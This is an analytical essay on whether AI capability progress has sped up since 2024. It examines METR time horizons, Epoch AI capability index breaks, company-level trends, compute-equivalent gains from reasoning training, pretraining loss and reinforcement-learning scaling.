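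Uncertainty about how long tasks take people seems to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, for tasks that only a few people had tried, and for tasks whose length METR had guessed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, METR would have recorded those tasks as shorter than they really are, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than METR estimated.

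The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, between about 2 and 30 minutes, is a more serious problem for comparisons across 2024. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. Most of the growth between them therefore fell in a range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Later growth is unaffected because it was above that range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 113 days. Measured from o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, the doubling time is 158 days. Both doubling times are shorter than 196 days but longer than the 89 days for 2024 onwards.

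The task set then became too easy to show whether the rate of progress had changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America, citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the horizon has continued to grow exponentially on the revised plot that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, although models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

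### Whether reasoning models caused the break

Epoch AI's first break date, in April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but it is compatible with a change that began on the day of that release. The two lines in that test had to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. If a jump did occur in September 2024, the fitted frontier would have had to start climbing earlier to reach the higher scores in time. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models show how large this effect could be. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024.

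The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence that reasoning models are not the only cause. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024), or 1.3 points a year, and then to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), or 11.3 points a year. The reported 6 points a year averages a very slow year and a fast one. A straight line also fits these models' scores poorly. GPT-4 is three points above the line, GPT-4 Turbo two below and GPT-4.5 two above, as one would expect if progress had accelerated.

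Non-reasoning models released after September 2024 may have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. That can't explain the records that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set earlier, in May and June 2024. The frontier rose by 2.4 points in the ten weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, a rate of about 12 points a year, but that gain is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4 Turbo's score. METR's original measurements show a similar rise, from a time horizon of 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

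GPT-4's unusual lead explains much of the slow year. The first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. Because the frontier includes only the best score so far, it stayed flat while other developers improved quickly. Between February 2023 and April 2024, the best score of any Llama model rose from 109.7 to 122.6, or about 11 points a year. Models that are catching up usually improve faster than the frontier, but these scores show that progress had not stalled across the whole field.

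A trend that starts with GPT-4 starts at a peak, which makes the early slope too low. Epoch AI's first test covered models from December 2021 onward and so included the steep rise up to GPT-4, which is one reason it found 8 points a year. That figure is less reliable because early models have few benchmark scores. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG, which held the record in early 2022, has a 90% interval of 94 to 127.

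The size of the speed-up also depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores only 121.9. If the March version's true score were also about 121.9, the frontier would have gained 5.3 points a year until GPT-4 Turbo, instead of 1.3. Progress would still have sped up in 2024, but only about twofold.

Faster growth in training compute does not seem to be the cause. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that GPT-5, released more than two years later, used about 6.6 × 10^25, roughly three times as much. At the average Llama slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, this accounts for fewer than 5 of the 24 points between the two models. Using the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 raises the figure to about 9. OpenAI's pretraining loss also shows no break in 2024. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)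 report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell slowly until early 2026 and then about seven times faster.

Non-reasoning models were probably already improving faster by mid-2024 than in the year after GPT-4. Reasoning models then brought a jump in capability and perhaps a further increase in the yearly rate, from about 11 points to 14. Epoch AI's data isn't enough to confirm the increase in rate. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025 and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so the reasoning line also reflects anything else that changed after that date.

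### OpenAI's break and Anthropic's

Combining all companies into one frontier can hide differences between them. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break in the industry's trend came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and then set most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

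Epoch AI's table largely supports this account. Of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The rates below are measured from the first to the last score in each period.

| Company | Period | Company's best ECI score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 136.6 to 161.7 | 15.6 |
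| Anthropic | July 2023 to September 2025 | 119.5 to 146.9 | 12.3 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22.4 |

OpenAI's first rate is so low because it begins with GPT-4. Anthropic's progress was steady until late 2025. A straight line from Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes within about two points of every model in between that set a new best score for Anthropic. Its later rate is much less certain because it depends heavily on which model is last. Ending with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, would lower the rate from 22 to 16 points a year.

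nostalgebraist thinks that both companies' breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. On this view the frontier has not doubled its speed twice. Two companies each doubled theirs once, and Anthropic became the frontier after its turn came. One difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier, but Anthropic's best score then rose at only about 9 points a year until September. The explanation works only if the lasting gain came from scaling up this kind of training, months after Anthropic first used it.

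METR gives a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential data about training runs, unreleased models and the company's research. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

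Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation runs as follows:

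1. Training compute and better methods both raise capability. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not increase, the amount of work must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
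3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. This matches Cotra's figure, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

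OpenAI's record is a possible test, since its researchers also use AI. If automation is the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up at around the same time as Anthropic. Its best score rose at an annual rate of 21 points between October 2025 and April 2026, up from a rate of less than 10 over the preceding ten months. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did not beat the April score, and extending the period to July lowers the rate to 15. These periods are too short to distinguish the two explanations. A steady rate at Anthropic from now on wouldn't rule out automation either, since the increasing difficulty of finding improvements could offset growing help from AI.

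### Whether the scales can show an acceleration

All these comparisons are valid only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this is not true of any measure of AI capability. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same difference in temperature, a small gain in benchmark score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If each ECI point on the reasoning line represented a little less than half as much ability as a point on the earlier line, the acceleration would disappear.

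The ECI and the time horizon could both be distorted in the same way, so their agreement does not fully answer this objection. Both are based largely on self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so more of this training would raise both measures faster than it raised general ability. The correlation that Ho and colleagues found between the two measures would remain high.

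GPT-4.5, the first non-reasoning model to beat o1-mini's score, came out five and a half months after o1-mini. That delay depends only on how the scale ranks the models, not on the spacing between scores. If a section of the scale were stretched, every company should appear to speed up at the same score. OpenAI's break came at about 129, but Anthropic's models passed that score without a clear change of pace. Anthropic's break came at about 147, and OpenAI's models had not sped up when they passed that score. Uneven spacing alone is therefore unlikely to explain both breaks. Heavier training on checkable tasks still could, if the two companies increased it at different times.

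Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have made a particular effort and programs can easily check answers. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. But exponential growth alone does not imply that the rate changed in 2024.

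METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but they don't show that models are improving at it more slowly. To test for a change in the rate of improvement, researchers would need benchmarks that cover many generations of models. Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks was the main limitation of its analysis.

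## Reasoning models compared with models of equal pretraining

The yearly trends combine the effects of reasoning training with those of everything else that changed from 2024 onwards. Comparing two models with the same pretraining, only one of which had reasoning training, removes much of this problem. Any difference in their scores must come from post-training or from longer answers. Developers rarely disclose which base model a reasoning model started from, so for two years outsiders had to guess the pairs. They can check those guesses against the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

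### The compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1

Ho and Berg's estimate that reasoning was worth about ten times as much compute comes from an article they wrote for Epoch AI in 2025. They calculated a compute-equivalent gain, which here is the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to grow for it to match o1 without reasoning training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models.
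2. Choose a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model it probably started from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find the point on the curve where the score equals o1's, and read off the pretraining compute.
4. Divide this figure by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the curve passes through 50% at GPT-4o's compute and 75% at ten times that compute. If a reasoning model built on GPT-4o scores 75%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

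The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9× for o1-high, o1 at its highest reasoning setting. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME exam, and for o1-preview, o1 at its medium setting, and o3. The early reasoning models typically gained around 10×.

Reasoning training also takes compute, but Ho and Berg think it added less than 20% to what the non-reasoning model had used. Counting the full 20% would lower the gain on GPQA Diamond from 9× to 7.5×. The larger gains are also hypothetical because there may not be enough text in the world to pretrain a model with a hundred times as much compute. Generated text could fill the gap, but would probably change how scores rise with compute.

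In a second case, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6. Their estimates of the gain range from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens, its gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement from Anthropic that Willison quotes. If costs rise in proportion to compute, getting the same improvement from pretraining alone would have cost hundreds of millions.

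Ho and Berg could not extend the method to other developers. They had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1, the reasoning model built from it, is also difficult because V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

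### How far to trust the tenfold figure

The result depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, especially near the top of a benchmark. In the invented example, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.1 per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 50% to 55% then takes 1.5 times as much compute, but going from 90% to 95% takes almost five times as much. A few lucky answers can therefore multiply the estimate when scores are already near the maximum. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models on MMLU-Pro, going from 50% to 75% would take more than 200 times as much compute, instead of ten times as in the example.

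The curve through OpenAI's GPT models is also probably too steep, because some of the gains along it came from better methods rather than more compute. Ho and Berg acknowledge that this could make their estimates too low. If better methods accounted for a third of the slope in the example, matching a score of 75% through pretraining would take 32 times as much compute instead of ten times as much.

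Some of the pairs may not share the same pretraining. Ho and Berg consider the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because o3 may have started from GPT-4.1. Their Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic described the newer model, without extended thinking, as an "upgraded version" of the older one. The estimated gain also combines the effect of reasoning training with that of the longer answers that came with it, so a larger token budget raises the estimate even when the model is the same.

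Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer or mixture-of-experts designs, at least on the benchmarks they used. Byrnes estimates a two- to threefold gain from mixture-of-experts, which supports the comparison with those designs. The comparison with the Transformer is doubtful, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs in Gundlach's experiments was already 26-fold in very small runs.

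### Benchmarks with little or no gain

Reasoning helped more on some benchmarks than on others. Ho and Berg examined the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. About a tenth of these benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others showed a gain of more than five percentage points.

GeoBench is the clearest case of a task where reasoning models gain little. The model estimates the coordinates where a photograph was taken, and reasoning models score barely above the earlier trend for non-reasoning models. A creative writing benchmark by Lech Mazur shows a similar pattern, and OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. On tasks like these, the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1, compared with about 10 in mathematics.

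Ho and Berg suggest that progress is easiest where a program can check the answer, since this gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Developers have also worked harder on mathematics than on locating photographs, and GeoBench may depend more on visual perception than on reasoning. Each explanation has exceptions. VPCT also involves images, but reasoning models do notably better on it. AidanBench tests creative, open-ended answers, and o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5 on it, although GPT-4.5 has a reputation for good writing and probably had more training compute. It is therefore hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a new benchmark.

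The small share of benchmarks without a gain may overstate the advantage of reasoning models, because most benchmarks favour easily checked questions, on which these models do best. A set of benchmarks with more writing, negotiation or management tasks might show a smaller gain.

### Same loss, different scores

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses and listing both companies' losses alongside capability scores. Readers can use these figures to find models that predicted text about equally well but differed in how well they solved problems.

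His capability scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to third-party notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and applied it to about 300 models, mostly from public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

机器之心 gives the following figures from Kaplan's charts.

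| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measured loss on different text and in different units, as Faisal notes, so losses can only be compared within a company. GPT-4o's higher number doesn't mean it predicts text less well than Claude. The capability scores look sound for these models despite the differences between the two indices. On the public index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o3 146.8. The gap on the public index is therefore 18 points instead of 22, which is still very large for models with almost the same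 loss.

These losses support the pairs that Ho and Berg had to guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same reported loss as both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o. A shared base model is the simpler explanation for these matches, though two separate pretraining runs could reach the same loss by coincidence. The evidence for o3 is weaker because its loss differs from GPT-4o's by 0.002, which is consistent with either GPT-4o or another base model of similar quality.

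The Claude figures are also compatible with the earlier central estimate of a gain equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute. The ECI score rose by 7.6 points from Claude 3.6 to 3.7. At the average Llama slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that rise is equivalent to using 6.7 times as much compute. The lower and higher Llama slopes that Ho and colleagues used give factors of 14 and 5.

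The estimates agree less well for o1. Its lead of 15.5 points over GPT-4o corresponds to 48 times as much compute at the average Llama slope and 26 times at the highest of the three slopes, compared with 9 times on GPQA Diamond. The steepness of the GPT curve could account for part of this difference, because it makes each extra point appear to require less compute. The conversion is also an extrapolation, since the best Llama model scored only 129. Ten times as much compute therefore seems a reasonable lower estimate of o1's gain on tests that suit reasoning models, and the true figure could be several times higher.

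GPT-4.5 shows the gain from better pretraining without reasoning training. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. If scores had kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a non-reasoning model would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain, so reaching that level from GPT-4o would have taken almost three years. OpenAI released o3 within 11 months of GPT-4o. The calculation is based on just two models, and GPT-4.5 probably also benefited from newer post-training, in which case the loss would have had to fall even further.

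Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 still scores four points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the AECI. Its larger pretraining run improved general capability, even if the gain didn't extend to coding, one of the most valuable uses.

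### What equal loss leaves open

Loss is an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. OpenAI measured it on held-out text from its own codebase, and the company admits the sample is small, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it should not affect comparisons of GPT-4o with o1.

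A more serious problem is that equal loss reliably indicates equal ability only if the pretraining data is also the same, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. If o3's base model had been trained on more mathematics than GPT-4o, for instance, it might have been a better starting point for reasoning training without being any better at predicting OpenAI's code. This problem doesn't apply to two models that really share a base.

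Even when two models have identical pretraining, the cause of the later model's gain is uncertain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but the losses alone show only that the gain came after pretraining, and other post-training can also raise scores. For example, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points more than its predecessor at the same loss, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model.

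Kaplan chose these examples to argue against an OpenAI proposal that companies pace AI development by agreeing on limits based partly on pretraining loss. He objected that such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The pairs suit this argument well because they come from the months when reasoning training first appeared. They show how large a gain at fixed loss can be, but forecasting also requires knowing how fast such gains continue.

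### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this rate in November 2026 with models whose weights anyone can download. He took the 19 reasoning models with both a known ECI score and an available base model that he could run. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he calculated the base model's loss on text that was newer than the training data of every model in the study. He then fitted the equation

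ECI score = constant + a × loss of the base model + b × release date

Here, a is the effect of loss among models of the same age, and b is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Ivanov adjusted the loss for differences in how models divide text into tokens, because a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

At fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same relationship holds among the best of these models, about half of their progress would have continued even if the base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

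At the average Llama slope, a gain of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 5.6 every year (interval 3.3 to 9.5). Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so this estimate excludes the initial jump from non-reasoning models. Scores at a given loss evidently kept rising after that jump. This matters for extrapolation because a single tenfold gain from reasoning would have raised scores without changing the old slope.

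The result does not depend much on the text used to measure loss. Ivanov got similar answers with three mixtures, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous data. The choice of text therefore seems to make little difference, at least in open-weight models, which bears on the criticism that newer models look better in OpenAI's figures because they train more heavily on code and the test is made of code. Some individual datasets agreed less closely, and restricting the analysis to one developer changed the estimate more, though the original 52% stayed within the error bars.

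Nineteen models over eighteen months are still a small sample, and the largest uncertainty is whether they resemble closed frontier models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. Release date is also a proxy for everything that improved over time, including longer answers, tuning to benchmarks and training on the outputs of stronger models. The last of these helps models catch up to stronger ones, so its contribution to b may not apply at the frontier.

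The 52% ratio may not hold at the frontier, because it divides an average improvement across models of all sizes by the progress of the record-holders alone. If post-training helped small models more than large ones, for example, the share at the frontier would be below 52%.

Gains at fixed loss have sometimes been much faster at the leading companies. From June 2024 to February 2025, Anthropic's AECI score rose by 10.5 points with no reported change in loss, a rate of about 16 points a year. That period includes the one-time arrival of reasoning training, but the score also rose by 4.7 points between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, while the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. A single step could reflect a well-timed release, so it doesn't establish a yearly rate, but it makes it risky to assume that 6.9 points is an upper limit for closed models.

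### What pretraining compute still predicts

Better base models still lead to better finished models when other things are equal. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, which is also a non-reasoning model but is older and has a higher loss. Ivanov's equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Release date alone could hardly account for that much, because the models differ more than a hundredfold in size. Anthropic's recent models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. 机器之心 reports both loss and AECI for seven of them from June to November 2026, including three that Anthropic has not released. Ranking them by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that two adjacent models swap places. But ranking them by date matches the capability order just as well, because loss fell and post-training improved over the same months.

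A forecast of an actual score needs both pieces of information. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, with loss on one axis and AECI on the other, predicts a score of about 128 for o3. o3 actually scored 21 points higher, a gap equal to roughly two and a half years of progress at the rate before April 2024. This error would remain even if the controlled experiments that relate compute to loss were perfectly accurate, because it arises in the step from loss to score.

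The error will usually be in the same direction. Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A base model with low loss should be at least as capable as earlier models with that loss, if its post-training is at least as good. High loss is much weaker evidence of low capability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to many words in the test, but it could be as capable as any other model.

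The pairs and the regression do not show whether reasoning training raises every base model's score by the same amount. Ivanov's equation assumes that it does, so the old curve only moves upwards each year. Earlier techniques sometimes helped larger models more and sometimes helped them less. Step-by-step reasoning helped only the larger LaMDA models, while extra mathematics training helped the 8B Llama 3 much more than the 405B one. If stronger base models gain more from reasoning training, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute now raises scores by more points than it did before 2024. If they gain less, it raises scores by fewer. Measuring this would require a developer to give the same reasoning training to base models of several sizes.

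## What reinforcement learning and longer answers buy

Plots of scores against pretraining compute leave out two kinds of computation that set a reasoning model apart from its base model. These are reinforcement learning, which the developer does once, and inference compute, which the model uses for every answer. Over the ranges that developers have published, scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of each. The slopes are less certain than those for pretraining, and they are hard to separate because reinforcement learning enables a model to make good use of a long answer.

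### OpenAI's o1 curves

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, with one attempt at each problem. One plots accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them, and the points in both charts rise in a nearly straight line.

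Readers can still estimate how much accuracy a tenfold increase in compute adds, but they can't tell how much compute the line starts from, so they don't know how much further a developer can afford to extend it. The chart would look the same whether reinforcement learning used a thousandth as much compute as pretraining or an equal amount. In the first case, a tenfold increase would raise total training compute by less than 1%, while in the second it would multiply the total by 5.5.

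Without the numbers, it is also easy to overlook that the two charts probably cover different amounts of compute. A comment on *o1 a technical primer* points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but not on each answer.

A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns readers not to miss this. The extra running time was noticeable from the start. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours to run on 400 puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

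### Better answers and longer answers

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from better answers of the same length and how much from longer ones. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, summarises the result: most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in his example. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, as follows:

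1. Plot the reasoning model's scores at several answer lengths, with length on a logarithmic axis, and draw a line through them.
2. Add the base model to the chart and measure how far it lies below the line. This is the gain at equal length.
3. Attribute the rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
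|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had suggested, using the same data, that training and longer answers each contributed about half. They credited training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with extended thinking off. Ord's correction seems right, because even then the model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of that gain came from length.

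Dividing the gain between reinforcement learning and longer answers is still partly a convention. Without reinforcement learning, the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28 points on MATH Level 5 required both the training and the length. Those points measure how much a user loses by keeping the reasoning model's answers short, not how much the base model would gain by writing more.

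Ord estimates that reinforcement learning raised the training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1%, but that their best scores required around 30 times as much inference compute per answer.

### The price of a GPT-sized step

Ord also used OpenAI's charts to compare the two slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart from the launch of o3 supports this figure, showing that a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3 raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

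To bring in pretraining, Ord relied on earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times as much training compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A step of the same size would therefore require about

- 100 times as much pretraining compute
- 1,000 times as much inference compute
- 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute

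The last figure is extremely sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute produced twice the gain, the factor would fall from a million to a thousand. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives reasons why the slope might be steeper. Ord worked from only a few data points and unlabelled axes. In later experiments, one training recipe had more than twice the slope of a widely used alternative, though these experiments used far less compute than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

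The conversion from inference compute to pretraining compute also looks doubtful, at least for mathematics. If a hundredfold increase in pretraining equals a thousandfold increase in inference, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute should add about 45 points on AIME. Denain found that it added only about 17 points on MATH Level 5, close to the roughly 16 that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added on AIME. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in difficulty, but it doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning is only a third as productive as pretraining per tenfold increase. Reinforcement learning may well be that much less productive on tasks where programs can't easily check the answers.

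Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but a pass-or-fail task gives it at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that, for tasks that take a million tokens, reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

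A constant disadvantage would move the curve to the right without making it less steep, but answers that lengthen during training would flatten it. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. This alone would halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Developers could then recover some of the slope by keeping answers short.

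Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has also enabled models to do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's longer tasks.

### Whether long answers stay expensive

Ord expected most further gains to require even longer answers, whose cost developers can't spread over many users as they can the cost of a training run. Epoch AI agrees that this cost is large at first but thinks it falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that result. Its tokens cost more, so the price of the result fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that the price falls five- to tenfold a year.

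Some of this comes from cheaper chips and more efficient software. Developers can also have a strong model reason at length, keep the answers that prove correct, and train a smaller or later model on them. Peter, a commenter on Ord's post, argued in February 2026 that this loop turns some of the gains from inference into later gains from training. He added that comparisons of public models can't establish a stable law, because the base model, the post-training and the test settings often change together. Epoch AI makes a similar point about distillation but warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

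Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a more direct way to shorten answers. Meta rewarded its model for correct answers but penalised long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved further by lengthening its answers again. Longer answers were therefore only one of the ways reinforcement learning raised its scores.

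These replies weaken Ord's conclusion about cost more than they weaken his measurement of the first reasoning models. If later models learn what earlier models worked out in long answers, they will score higher at a given answer length, and on a plot of scores against training compute the gain will look like the result of better data or methods.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Charts of released models can't show whether more reinforcement learning would keep helping under a fixed recipe. The first large controlled test was by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, with 16 attempts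 at each. They then fitted the curve

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

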